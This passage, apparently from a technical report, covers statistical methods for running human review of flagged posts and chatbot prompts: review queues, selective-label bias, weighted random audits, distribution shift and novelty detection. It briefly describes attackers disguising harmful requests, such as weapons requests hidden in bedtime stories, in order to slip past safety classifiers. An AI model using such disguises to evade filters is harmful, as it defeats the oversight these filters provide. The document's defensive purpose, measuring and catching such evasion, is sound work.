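In practice, nobody knows at the start how harmful each type of post is, so the system has to learn this from the reviews it requests. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) describes this problem in a moderation system that either removes a post or requests a review. Avoiding unnecessary reviews saves work now, but reviews of uncertain content improve later decisions.

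A standard approach in bandit research is optimism, where the system replaces the unknown loss r with the highest value that is plausible given the labels so far. Types with few labels then look more worth reviewing, and their estimates fall towards the truth as labels arrive. Lykouris and Weng showed that optimism can fail completely.

In their example, 50% of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but texts stay visible much longer. Leaving up a harmful post or taking down a harmless one causes a loss of 1 per period. Reviewing a text saves more than reviewing a video, even on the most optimistic estimate for videos, so the text queue is always longer and reviewers take posts from it, almost certainly never seeing a video. With no video labels, the system estimates the average harm of videos as zero and leaves them all up.

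With full knowledge, the system would still not send videos to reviewers but would remove them automatically, cutting the expected loss per video from 0.95 to 0.05 per period. A few labels would bring this reduction for every later video. Optimism does not count this benefit because it overestimates only a review's effect on the post under review and leaves out better decisions on posts that nobody will read.

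#### A small queue for labels

Lykouris and Weng's learning version, OLBACID, adds a separate queue for posts whose labels would help with later decisions. This queue holds at most one post at a time:

1. For each type, estimate the average net harm h of keeping a post, and put a confidence interval of ±σ√(8 ln t / n) around it, where n is the number of labels for that type, t is the current period and σ measures how much the harm varies.
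2. If the interval extends both below −γ and above γ, the labels do not yet show whether to keep or remove such posts. If the label queue is empty, put the new post there. Here γ is a small tolerance equal to β, and has nothing to do with the price of a review in the earlier formula.
3. Otherwise, apply the usual admission rule with the optimistic estimate of r.
4. Review the post in the label queue before any other.

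In a simulation of 100,000 periods based on the texts and videos, the purely optimistic version reviewed no videos, while OLBACID soon learned that they were harmful. With the settings used, videos would stop qualifying for the label queue after roughly 80 to 110 labels, out of about 38,000 videos. OLBACID's advantage was largest when videos had a medium lifetime, because wrong decisions on very short-lived videos do little harm and the optimistic version does send long-lived ones to reviewers.

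The guarantee for OLBACID adds the loss from learning to BACID's guarantee. It is about w√(Kℓ_max) + Kℓ_max/√T, plus terms that shrink faster as T grows. Running the system four times as long roughly halves the second term.

Limiting the label queue to one post does not limit its share of reviewers' time. Harm and benefit balance exactly for the texts in the simulation, so by the formula they would keep qualifying until they had about 1.8 million labels. But learning whether to keep or remove them by default has no value, since both actions have the same expected loss. This wastes little time in the example, because texts are also the best posts to review for the decision itself. A team with many such types could cap the label queue's share of reviewers' time and reserve another share for random audits.

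Some reviewers could instead do nothing but label training data. Lykouris and Weng argue that this wastes capacity, because a fixed labelling team cannot help when the number of posts surges. With one shared budget, the same review can both decide what happens to a post and provide a training label. Labelling then takes extra time only where the ordinary queue would not provide the data the classifier needs.

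#### From two types to real traffic

Real prompts are too varied to sort into a few types, each with its own running average. A third version of the algorithm describes each type by a list of features and assumes that its expected losses are a weighted sum of those features, so a label on one type also informs the estimates for similar types. It groups waiting posts that take about equally long to review and measures congestion by counting the posts in each group. Its guarantee depends on the number of features and groups, and no longer on the number of types.

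Lykouris and Weng call their model stylised. It assumes that reviewers are never wrong, that the system knows how long each post will attract views, and that the harmfulness of each type of post stays the same. An operator with fallible reviewers could replace r with the expected risk reduction (0.73 instead of 0.98 for the pesticide question), but the proofs do not cover this. The simulations use two invented types, which in the second case were chosen to expose the failure of optimism. They show that this failure can happen, but not how often it happens on a real platform.

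### Dividing hours among kinds of harm

Large platforms also plan staffing days or weeks ahead, before they know which posts will arrive. A strict order of priority among kinds of harm can then leave some queues with no reviewers. Makhijani and colleagues simulated three groups of queues, A, B and C, with most of the valuable jobs in A and C. Reviewers either worked through A, B and C in that order, or gave 60% of their time to A and C combined and 40% to B. With few reviewers, the strict order prevented more harm because nearly all the time went to A. With more reviewers, the 60/40 split prevented more because the strict order spent time on B before reaching C. Ranking all jobs by value per minute would avoid this mistake if the predicted values were accurate enough.

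Allouah, Kroer and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and fair work allocation*, studied how Meta could divide the hours of the companies that supply its reviewers. Each company can handle only some categories of content, depending on its reviewers' languages and training. The plan first has to cover the forecast workload in every category. It then shares out the spare hours, as protection against forecasts that turn out too low, by maximising:

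Σ Bᵢ × log(capacity given to category i − forecast workload of category i)

The weight Bᵢ is the importance of category i. The logarithm makes the first spare hours in a category count for much more than later ones, so every category gets some. Suppose reviewers have 100 hours, hate speech needs 50, spam needs 20, and every reviewer handles both equally well. With equal weights, each category gets 15 of the 30 spare hours. If hate speech has twice the weight of spam, it gets 20 and spam gets 10.

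An operator who trusted its forecasts and its estimates of harm would instead give every spare hour to the category where it would prevent the most harm. Equal shares make more sense when the forecasts are poor and, as Allouah and colleagues point out, different people within the company are responsible for different categories. But equal shares don't account for how unpredictable each category is. If spam volumes hardly vary while hate speech can double overnight, the spare hours for spam will mostly go unused, and the operator should give hate speech a larger weight.

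The companies also prefer schedules that change little from day to day, since moving people between categories takes staffing and training. Allouah and colleagues therefore developed a version that favours smooth schedules. In all versions, fairness applies to categories of content, so a fair plan could still give one person the most disturbing material every day. An operator that wants to protect its reviewers has to add a separate limit on each person's hours.

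## How selective review distorts the data

When reviewers spend their hours on the prompts that are most valuable to review, they label an unusual part of the traffic, so an operator cannot use those labels alone to estimate how common harm is in the rest. The selection itself causes this distortion, so it occurs even when users and attackers do not change their behavior.

### Labels that exist only where someone looked

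Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as one example. A court finds out whether a defendant returns to court only if a judge releases that defendant. Anyone who tests a prediction program on court records therefore has no outcomes for the defendants whom judges kept in jail, and those defendants probably differ from the ones released.

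On social platforms, a post that the algorithm does not send to reviewers gets no label. Lykouris and Weng cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers for April to June 2023. That is about four million posts per reviewer each month, so nearly all posts go unlabelled.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, described the same gap in records of small loans. A lender learns whether someone repays only if a loan officer approved the loan, so the records can show how a program stricter than the officers would have performed, but not a more lenient one. Suppose the officers refused 10 applicants in every 100 whom the program would have approved. On these ten, the program could make anywhere from ten more mistakes than the officers, if all would have defaulted, to ten fewer, if all would have repaid.

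A lender finds out when an approved loan goes bad, but the operator of an AI system usually doesn't find out that an answer was harmful unless someone reads it. The operator can collect the missing data much more easily than a judge, who can't release defendants at random to see who comes back. Reviewers can read a random sample of prompts, though this takes some time and intrudes somewhat on users' privacy.

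The gap is harder to correct when people choose the cases. D'Amour noted that human decisions may depend on things nobody recorded. A user who reports a conversation, for example, may know something about the other person that the text does not show. If a score alone decides which prompts people read, the reason for the selection is recorded. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* reports that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even without such hidden reasons, and proposes using the consistency of experts' decisions to fill part of the gap. This could work where the experts are right, but it would repeat any errors they share.

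Selection can also give a false picture of which harms are common. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, looked for rule-breaking comments that moderators had left up in 97 popular communities on Reddit. Personal attacks were the most common violation, but moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry. They removed about one in 20 violations in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. A count based on removals alone would therefore miss most violations and overstate the share that were pornography or bigotry.

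Park and colleagues could not read every comment, so they trained classifiers on comments that moderators had removed and comments that had stayed up. They set the classifiers to catch 99% of violations and had people check a sample of the flagged comments. They estimated that about 6% of comments broke the rules in 2016 and 4% in 2020. These estimates may be too low, because the 99% figure comes from tests on comments that moderators had removed, and the classifiers could catch a smaller share of the violations that moderators tend to overlook.

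### Mistakes that more labels do not correct

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, gave an example, using points on a line, in which uncertainty sampling settles on a wrong answer and stays there however many labels people supply. To apply it to prompts, suppose a classifier ranks them by how openly they mention weapons and can learn only a single cut-off, above which it calls everything harmful. The traffic has four groups, in rising order of openness. Each group's share of the traffic is taken from Dasgupta and Hsu's example, and the shares do not resemble those of real traffic.

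| Group | Share of traffic | True label |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of weapons | 45% | Harmless |
| Coded slang for weapons | 5% | Harmful |
| Vague mentions | 5% | Lower half harmless, upper half harmful |
| Open requests | 45% | Harmful |

Training starts with a few random labels. With five, there is a 59% chance that all of them come from the two large groups. When that happens, the classifier places its cut-off among the vague mentions, selects prompts close to it for labelling, and gradually moves it to the middle of that group. It never selects the coded slang because it scores those prompts as clearly harmless. Its error rate stays at 5%, although a cut-off below the slang would reduce it to 2.5%. A more flexible classifier could represent the right answer, but it would still have no labels for the slang.

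The same thing can happen below an uncertainty band. Suppose 10,000 prompts a week put their request inside a bedtime story. The classifier gives each a 0.02% chance of being harmful, which is below the band, but 2% of them are harmful. Nobody reads them, so 200 harmful prompts get through each week, for a loss of 20,000 units. Blocking all 10,000 would reduce the loss to 9,800 units. Retraining improves the scores inside the band, so the classifier appears to be getting better while this mistake remains. If reviewers also read a random 1% of low-scoring prompts, they would see about 100 of the bedtime stories each week. About two would be harmful, and a closer look could separate these from the five or so harmless ones flagged by mistake.

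Dasgupta and Hsu solved this by sampling at random within clusters. Software first sorts the unlabelled examples into a tree of clusters, with large clusters dividing into smaller ones. People label random examples from a cluster, and the software calculates a confidence interval for the share of each label there. It splits mixed clusters and assigns more of the later reviews to them than to clusters that look nearly pure. The labels give a fair estimate for each cluster because every draw within it is random.

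Their method ends by giving every prompt in a cluster the cluster's most common label. But if allowing a harmful prompt has a loss of 100 and blocking a harmless one has a loss of 1, an operator would block any cluster in which more than about 1% of prompts were harmful. Clearing a cluster would then take 299 harmless labels in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, which is about a week's work at 300 labels a week.

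### Weighting labels by their chance of selection

An operator who knows each prompt's chance of review can correct for the selection by weighting each reviewed prompt by the inverse of that chance (importance weighting). A reviewed prompt that had a 1 in 10 chance counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar prompts that nobody reviewed.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, used this idea on a stream. When a prompt arrives, the algorithm sets a probability of review p, based on the prompt and the labels so far, and makes a random draw with that probability. If a person labels the prompt, it joins the training data with a weight of 1/p. After T prompts, the estimated average loss of a classifier is:

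estimated loss = (1/T) × Σ (Q / p) × loss on the prompt

Q is 1 if someone reviewed the prompt and 0 if not. Since Q equals 1 with probability p, Q/p averages 1, so every prompt counts once on average, whatever its chance of review. The estimate is therefore unbiased, or correct on average.

Weighting requires every prompt to have a known chance of review, p, that is above zero. Very small values of p are also a problem because they produce huge weights. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that if p never falls below a minimum, p_min, training needs at most 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary training. In the worst case, that is 200 times as many for a minimum of 10% and 20,000 times as many for 1%. Their method sets p according to how much the classifiers still under consideration disagree about the loss on a prompt. In their experiments, two versions of it needed substantially fewer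 labels than ordinary training.

Weighting can't correct for prompts that have no chance of being selected. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) showed in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that the estimated total then falls short by exactly the losses on those prompts. A band with fixed edges excludes every prompt outside it. As a simple fix, they suggested following the selection rule most of the time and, with a small fixed probability, picking an example at random instead. OpenAI's random stream also gave ordinary traffic a chance of selection.

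### What 500 random reviews can show

Suppose that, of 100,000 prompts, reviewers read the 1,000 with the highest scores and 500 drawn at random from the other 99,000. They find 300 harmful prompts in the first set and one in the second. Assume for now that their verdicts are always right.

The top 1,000 prompts were certain to be reviewed, so each has a weight of 1. The others each had a 500/99,000 chance, or 1 in 198, so each reviewed prompt from that group has a weight of 198. The estimated number of harmful prompts is therefore 300 × 1 + 1 × 198 = 498, or about 0.5% of the traffic. Without weights, the estimated rate would be 301 of 1,500, or 20%, and the top 1,000 would appear to contain 300 of 301 harmful prompts, or 99.7%. With weights, they contain an estimated 300 of 498, or 60%.

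The estimate of 198 harmful prompts outside the top 1,000 is very uncertain because it depends on a single discovery. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 1,100. The random sample would have had a 2.5% chance of including any harmful prompts if only five of the 99,000 were harmful, and a 2.5% chance of including no more than one if 1,100 were. Dasgupta and Hsu noted that using the binomial distribution directly like this gives the most accurate intervals. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard errors would give a range from −190 to 586, which includes impossible negative values and has an upper limit that is far too low.

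The table shows how the interval narrows if reviewers keep finding one harmful prompt in every 500.

| Random reviews | Harmful prompts found | 95% interval for harmful prompts among the 99,000 | Share of all harmful prompts in the top 1,000 | Weeks at 300 reviews a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 5 to 1,100 | 21% to 98% | 2 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 54 to 506 | 37% to 85% | 7 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 95 to 364 | 45% to 76% | 17 |
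| 10,000 | 20 | 121 to 306 | 50% to 71% | 33 |

The first audit alone would not support a company's claim that its highest scores capture 90% of harmful prompts, or a critic's claim that they miss most of them. Combining smaller audits over several months would narrow the range as much as one large audit, provided the traffic does not change.

Finding no harmful prompts in a random 500 would not prove much either, because there would still be a 5% chance of that result if 590 of the 99,000 prompts were harmful. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 100 harmful prompts remain, reviewers would have to read about 2,900 without finding one. To show that fewer than ten remain, they would have to read about 26,000. A safety claim based on a random audit should therefore state the number of prompts read and the upper end of the confidence interval, because a small audit can find no harmful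 prompts even when hundreds remain.

The first audit is more useful for deciding what to do with the 99,000 prompts. Blocking them all would reduce the total loss only if more than about 980 were harmful. The best estimate is 198, so letting them through looks right, although the top of the interval is just high enough to leave some doubt.

In this example, the illustrative reviewer would raise about 25 false alarms among the 500 random prompts. Each has a weight of 198, so together they would add almost 5,000 nonexistent harmful prompts to the estimate. A second reviewer with the same error rate would still confirm about one of the 25, which is as many as the real discoveries. The few "harmful" verdicts in a random audit therefore warrant an expert panel, or at least several independent reviews. The illustrative reviewer also misses one harmful prompt in ten, but this changes the estimate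 far less.

### When to correct the training data

Weights that make a measurement fairer do not always make a classifier better. Farquhar and colleagues trained models on actively chosen examples, with and without a correction. The examples came from a fixed pool, where each choice changes the remaining examples' chances of selection, so plain weights of 1/p would have been biased. They derived this weight for the m-th example chosen:

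weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of labels, and q is the example's chance of being chosen next. If all the remaining examples are equally likely to be chosen, every weight is 1. In a pool of 99,000 with 500 labels, if the first example chosen was ten times as likely as average to be picked, its weight is about 0.1. If it was a tenth as likely, its weight is about 10.

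The correction helped when fitting a straight line to data. The corrected line used only a few labels but was nearly the same as one fitted to the whole pool. With neural networks that recognised handwritten digits, the correction made the results slightly worse. It also didn't help when the images, the type of network or the balance between the digits changed.

Selecting prompts by their text changes how often each kind appears in the training data, but not the correct label for any prompt. A simple model cannot fit every kind, so it will fit the most common ones at the expense of the rest. A flexible network can learn the unusual prompts without getting the ordinary ones wrong, so the proportions matter less.

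Farquhar and colleagues also found that two biases can cancel out. A network that overfits does better on its training examples than on new ones, which makes its training loss too low. Actively chosen examples are harder than average, which makes the loss too high. Removing only the second bias can make the network perform worse.

They recommended correcting the training data when overfitting is unlikely or one class is very rare, and found the correction less important when the training data already differ from the data the model will be used on. In prompt review, harmful prompts are extremely rare, which favors the correction, but a large language model fine-tuned on a few thousand labels can easily overfit, which counts against it. Their networks had only about 80,000 parameters, so the experiments are weak evidence about models with billions.

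A weight of 198 is also risky in practice, because the classifier trains as if it had seen the same prompt 198 times, and one wrong label can badly distort what it learns. Capping the weights limits this but brings back some of the bias. A team can train one classifier with weights and one without, then compare them on a random audit that neither used in training. Importance weights are appropriate in that comparison even if they made training worse, because neither classifier can overfit to the audit.

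### Labels chosen for an earlier classifier

Labels often stay in use after the classifier that selected them is replaced. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether such labels help train its replacement. They used three types of model common at the time: a support vector machine, which separates texts by their words, and two kinds of neural network. They used each model to select training examples by uncertainty sampling from four collections of short texts, such as film reviews and questions. They then trained all three models on each set of selected examples and compared the results with training on the same number of random examples.

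The table counts the results in their published accuracies, for training sets of 10% and 20% of each pool.

| Model that chose the examples | Comparisons | Better than random | Worse than random | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as the model trained on them | 24 | 17 | 6 | 1 |
| Different type | 48 | 20 | 27 | 1 |

The selected examples usually helped the model that chose them, but they were more likely to hurt than help a different model trained on them. The differences were modest, with the second model's accuracy ranging from 2.6 percentage points lower than with random selection to 1.9 points higher. When the task was instead to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text, the selected examples did at least as well as random ones in every combination of models.

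These are old, small models, and the text collections had no very rare class. In prompt review, a set of labels with many harmful examples should help almost any later classifier, because random selection would find so few. Labels chosen because one model was uncertain about them are less likely to help a different model. Before replacing a classifier, an operator could test this by training the new one separately on the old selected labels and on an equal number of random ones, then comparing the results.

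Lowell and colleagues pointed out that checking a selection strategy requires labels from a random sample, which defeats the purpose of active learning if the aim is to save labels. A safety team that already runs random audits has some of the labels it needs for the check.

Old labels can still be useful even if they do not suit the new classifier on their own. *Active Learning with Logged Data* (2018) proposed adding a few new labels, chosen to correct the bias in the old ones. Reweighting the old data requires knowing how the labeled cases were selected, and works poorly if they rarely included important ones. Collecting a new random sample ignores labels the team has already paid for. In the example with 100,000 prompts, the team would keep the labels for the top 1,000 and spend its new reviews on the other 99,000.

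To make this possible, the review system has to save each prompt's chance of selection and the version of the classifier that set it. Nobody can reliably reconstruct these from the labels alone.

### Choosing prompts for measurement

Most reviews in a random audit go to prompts like the soup recipe, which are almost certainly harmless. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) proposed choosing each test example with a probability proportional to the classifier's expected loss on it, then using Farquhar and colleagues' weights to remove the bias.

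One label would be enough to calculate a classifier's total loss if each prompt could be sampled with probability proportional to its loss. If Lᵢ is the loss on prompt i, that probability is Lᵢ/ΣL, and dividing the observed loss by it gives the total, ΣL, whichever prompt is drawn. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so real estimates vary, but better predictions of the losses reduce this variation.

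The classifier under test would underestimate its losses where it is confidently wrong, so Kossen and colleagues estimate them with a second model, called a surrogate. It can be an ensemble or a different type of model, and they recommend retraining it as test labels come in. If the surrogate is wrong, the final estimate becomes less precise but remains unbiased, provided every example still has some chance of selection.

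Testing and training can require different prompts. Labeling the lock-picking question does not help train the classifier, because experts split evenly on it. But the classifier will be wrong on about half of such prompts, and a fair measurement has to include those errors.

Selection bias also does more harm in testing than in training. A network trained on hard examples may still work well, but testing it on hard examples will overstate its average loss on ordinary traffic. Kossen and colleagues noted that the overstatement is greater for overconfident models, so a biased test could make the better of two classifiers look worse.

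#### How far to trust the scores

An operator can get some of the benefit by dividing the random audit into groups by score. Suppose the scores split the 99,000 prompts into a group of 9,000, of which 2% are harmful, and a group of 90,000, of which 0.02% are harmful, for a total of 198 harmful prompts. The table gives the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, for three ways to use 500 reviews. The last column shows what happens if the scores are wrong and 0.2% of the larger group is harmful.

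| Reviews of the 9,000 / the 90,000 | Standard error if the scores are right | Standard error if the larger group is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size (45 / 455) | about 198 | about 267 |
| 250 / 250 | 113 | 267 |
| 450 / 50 | 190 | 572 |

An even split is as precise as about 1,500 reviews drawn from all 99,000 prompts, and it loses nothing if the larger group is ten times worse than expected. Sending 450 reviews to the smaller group is barely more precise than an even split when the scores are right and much less precise when they are wrong, because each of the 50 prompts reviewed in the larger group has a weight of 1,800. The estimates are unbiased in every case, so the risk is a wide interval, or a false sense of security if those 50 reviews happen to find nothing.

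Another way to use the scores is to start from the classifier's predictions and let reviews correct them:

estimated rate = average score + average of (Q / p) × (label − score)

Both averages run over all prompts, and the second term is zero for any prompt that nobody reviewed. Bad scores make this estimate less precise but do not bias it. Zrnic and Candès (2024) developed active statistical inference, a general framework for calculating confidence intervals from model predictions and adaptively chosen labels.

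Predictions help little if the classifier scores nearly all the hidden harmful prompts near zero. Suppose the 99,000 scores add up to 20 expected harmful prompts and the 500 in the random sample add up to 0.1. If the sample contains one harmful prompt, the corrected estimate is 20 + 198 × (1 − 0.1) ≈ 198, about the same as the estimate without the scores. Zrnic and Candès's intervals also rely on large-sample approximations, which can be unreliable when an audit finds only one or two harmful prompts.

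### Keeping a guarantee while the sample changes

An operator who checks an audit every day and stops as soon as it looks good is likely to be misled by chance. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the operator fixes the sample size in advance. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) develops a guarantee that holds at every moment, even when earlier labels affect which items people label next.

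Applied to prompts, the method starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it as evidence accumulates. For each candidate threshold, it runs an imaginary bet that the share of prompts that are harmful and get through is below a limit θ. The bet starts with 1 unit of money. After each prompt, the method multiplies the money by:

1 + λ × (θ − (Q / p) × miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the prompt is harmful and would pass at that threshold, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the true share is θ or more, the bet cannot make money on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Once a threshold's bet reaches 20 units, the operator can therefore adopt that threshold with 95% confidence that it is safe.

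Every prompt must have at least a minimum chance of review. A miss found in a prompt that had a 1% chance of review counts as 100 misses, so λ must be small enough that one such miss cannot push the money below zero. Suppose θ is 0.1% and every prompt has a 1% chance of review. With the largest allowed λ, about 0.01, the money reaches 20 after about 300,000 prompts and 3,000 reviews if reviewers find no misses. A single miss would wipe out the money. Using half that λ would reduce the loss from a miss to half the money, but reaching 20 would take about 6,000 reviews.

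The method can require fewer labels if some prompts are more likely to be reviewed than others. Xu and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, the best chance of review is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss. Among prompts that would get through, one with a 4% chance of being harmful should be about twice as likely to be reviewed as one with a 1% chance. The method can also use the classifier's predictions, as in the formula above. Poor predictions slow it down, but the guarantee still holds.

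In simulations and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Xu and colleagues' adaptive methods came closer to the best threshold than labelling everything or choosing items at random, for the same number of labels. The methods set an unsafe threshold in fewer than 5% of runs. But the limit on errors in these tests was 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% in the example, and the labels were true answers instead of fallible verdicts. Xu and colleagues describe a chatbot's safety filter as one possible use but did not test one. Their guarantee also assumes that the distribution of new items does not change, and they left such changes to future work.

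## When attacks, users and rules change

Bands, weights and audits all work best when next week's prompts resemble last week's. Often they don't, because attackers find new ways to disguise their requests, events change what people ask about, and companies rewrite their rules. A difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it now receives is called distribution shift. It can affect a classifier from its first day in use, as OpenAI found when a model trained only on public examples did badly at spotting self-harm in production prompts.

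The right response depends on what has changed. The table gives an example of four kinds of change and their usual effects.

| Change | Example | Scores | Uncertainty band | Old labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of prompt | Weapons requests start to arrive inside bedtime stories | Wrong for the new prompts, often far too low | Can exclude the new prompts | Still right, but none cover the new prompts |
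| New base rate | Threats become five times as common during an election | Too low for all prompts | Has its edges at the wrong scores | Still right, but in the wrong proportions |
| New policy | The operator bans betting tips | Predict verdicts under the old rule | Selects prompts that were doubtful under the old rule | Wrong where the rule has changed |
| Users who adapt | People whose requests the system blocks try other wordings | Fall as users learn what gets through | Loses harmful prompts, mostly through its lower edge | Still right, but for wordings that users have dropped |

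Several of these can happen together. A ban on betting tips, for instance, will lead some users to disguise their requests for them.

### When harm becomes more common

Suppose harmful prompts rise from 0.1% to 0.5% of traffic and nothing else changes. The old scores are now too low. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), explained how to correct them without retraining the classifier. With two classes, their formula is simplest in odds:

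corrected odds = odds from the old score × (new odds of harm in the traffic ÷ old odds of harm in the traffic)

The odds that a prompt is harmful have risen from 1/999 to 1/199, so the correction multiplies every prompt's odds by 999/199, or about 5. A prompt scored 0.03% now has about a 0.15% chance of being harmful. That is above the band's lower edge of 0.056%, so the prompt moves from automatic approval to human review. The pesticide question rises from 2% to 9.3%, above the band's upper edge of 8.7%. The system should now block it, and a single "harmless" verdict is no longer enough to release it.

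An operator can get the same result by moving the cut-offs instead of changing the scores. On the old scores, the band now runs from 0.011% to 1.9%, and the threshold for blocking falls from 0.99% to 0.20%. The new lower edge may bring far more prompts into the queue than reviewers can read. A rule that weighs each review against the backlog, like the one Lykouris and Weng designed, would then admit only the prompts that are more valuable to review.

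The correction assumes that harmful and harmless prompts each look the same as before and that only their proportions have changed. If the whole increase came from one new scam, pesticide questions would be no more dangerous than they were last month, but the correction would block them for no reason.

Saerens and colleagues also pointed out that the training examples must be chosen by class alone, as when a medical study recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Uncertainty sampling violates this condition because it chooses prompts by their content. A team that trains on such labels should first calibrate the scores on a random audit, then apply the correction when the base rate changes.

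#### When nobody knows the new base rate

Saerens and colleagues estimate an unknown base rate from unlabelled data in three steps:

1. Start with the old base rate as the estimate.
2. Correct the score of every new prompt, using the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected scores to get a new estimate, and repeat from step 2 until it stops changing.

They tested this on artificial data, with a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test data, the procedure estimated its share at 14.7% on average. The correction still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true proportions. They also derived a statistical test for whether the proportions have changed. It detected every change they tried, in all ten runs, and gave no false alarms in the ten runs without a change.

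Rare harms are harder to estimate this way, because a small change in harmless traffic can look like a large change in harm. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. If the base rate of harmful prompts rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the flagged share of traffic rises from about 1.1% to 1.4%. The flagged share would rise by the same amount if the base rate stayed at 0.1% and the classifier began flagging 1.36% of harmless prompts, perhaps because a new film led users to ask harmless questions about bank robbery.

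Reading 100 flagged prompts would usually show which change had occurred. The illustrative reviewer would call about 31 of them harmful if the base rate had risen, but only about 10 if harmless prompts had changed.

#### Two incompatible assumptions

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) estimated how common toxic comments were on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube over time. It compares two assumptions researchers make when applying a classifier's results to new data. One is that each class looks the same as before, which leads to the odds correction. The other is that calibration stays the same, so 2% of the prompts given a score of 2% are still harmful.

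If more people started asking about weapons but the same share of each kind of question was harmful, calibration could stay the same. The base rate would rise, but more prompts would also get high scores. The scores would already reflect the rise, so multiplying the odds by five would count it twice.

An operator can test the assumptions by sending reviewers 300 prompts that score about 2%. If calibration has held, the illustrative reviewer will call about 20 of them harmful. If the odds correction is right, the reviewer will call about 39 harmful. According to *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, the choice of assumption matters less when the classifier separates the classes well. A perfect classifier would score every prompt 0 or 1, and the correction would leave those scores unchanged.

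### Choosing labels when the proportions differ

A change in proportions also affects which prompts are worth labelling. *Active Learning under Label Shift* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of building a classifier for New York's birds from photographs on the web. A snowy owl looks the same in New York as it does in web photographs, but the mix of species is different, so ordinary active learning would request many labels for species that are rare in New York.

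One remedy is to weight each label by how much more common its class is in the target data than in the available data. The weights become very large when the class is rare in the available data. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful and the training set should count both classes equally, each harmful label needs a weight of 500. Another is to pick examples in the desired proportions before labeling them. This avoids large weights but relies on the classifier's guesses about each example's class.

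Zhao and colleagues combined the two. Their method uses the classifier's predictions to draw a batch with equal numbers from each predicted class, favouring uncertain examples within each class. People label the batch, and the method then weights the labels to match the class proportions in the target data. For a service where 0.5% of prompts are harmful, half the batch would be prompts the classifier predicts are harmful. If the predictions were right, each harmful label would get a weight of 0.005/0.5 = 0.01 and each harmless one a weight of 0.995/0.5 = 1.99, so no single label could dominate the training.

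On three image collections, the method cut the number of labels active learning needed by up to 60%. Ordinary active learning became less effective as the proportions moved further apart, and in some tests it no longer beat random selection. These results are for known classes whose appearance stays the same when their proportions change. If the classifier confidently predicts that a new attack is harmless, the attack would fall in the harmless half with ordinary prompts, and the method would be unlikely to choose it.

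### How long a random audit takes to find a new attack

Suppose a new attack makes up 0.01% of traffic, the classifier scores it as safe, and reviewers read 200 random prompts a day. Their chance of seeing the attack on a given day is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%, so they take 50 days on average to see it for the first time. The table shows the wait for other attacks.

| Attack's share of traffic | Chance of a sighting on a given day | Average wait | Wait for a 95% chance of a sighting |
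|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | half a day | 1.5 days |
| 0.1% | 18% | 5 days | 15 days |
| 0.01% | 2% | 50 days | 150 days |
| 0.001% | 0.2% | 500 days | about 4 years |

On a service with a million prompts a day, an attack that makes up 0.01% of traffic sends 100 harmful prompts a day. About 5,000 get through in 50 days, for a loss of 500,000 units. The operator would need about 1,430 random reviews a day to cut the average wait before a reviewer sees one of these prompts to a week.

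Reviewers may also see the attack without recognising it. The illustrative reviewer misses one harmful prompt in ten, so the average wait until someone labels the attack "harmful" is nearly 56 days. By then the audit has produced more than 500 false alarms, and the second readings needed to identify them use about ten reviews a day.

A random audit will eventually find any attack that reviewers can recognise, however ordinary it looks. Other methods can be much faster, but each misses some kinds of attack.

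### Faster ways to find new attacks

#### Novelty detection and clustering

Software can look for prompts that are unlike the training data. Sangfor Technologies, which sells a classifier for screening chatbot traffic, has run such a system in production since April 2026. The system, described in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), represents the meaning of each conversation as a list of numbers, then finds the ten most similar training examples. The conversation's novelty score is its average distance from those ten.

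The software keeps conversations that are more novel than 99% of the training examples by the same measure. It groups similar ones into clusters and passes a cluster to security staff once it has at least 30 conversations. The staff decide whether the cluster represents a new kind of harm, a harmless new topic or noise.

If all the prompts in the example attack looked novel and fell into one cluster, that cluster would reach 30 members in about seven hours, whereas a random audit would take 50 days to find the first prompt. The minimum cluster size spares staff from reading isolated oddities, but it also hides any attack used only a few times. Prompts that share a disguise but ask about different subjects may be split among several clusters, each too small to be sent to a reviewer.

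Novelty detection also misses harm expressed in ordinary language. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that retrains on prompts its detector flags as unlike the earlier data. Ming and colleagues tested it on six threats that had got past Sangfor's classifier. Three were new disguises and three were new kinds of harmful content. For two kinds of misinformation, the detector flagged nothing, so the classifier never adapted. Its F1 on one of them was 0.19, compared with 0.99 for Sangfor's system after retraining. On the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples. Sangfor was comparing its own product with a rival method, but it released the test sets so that others can repeat the comparison.

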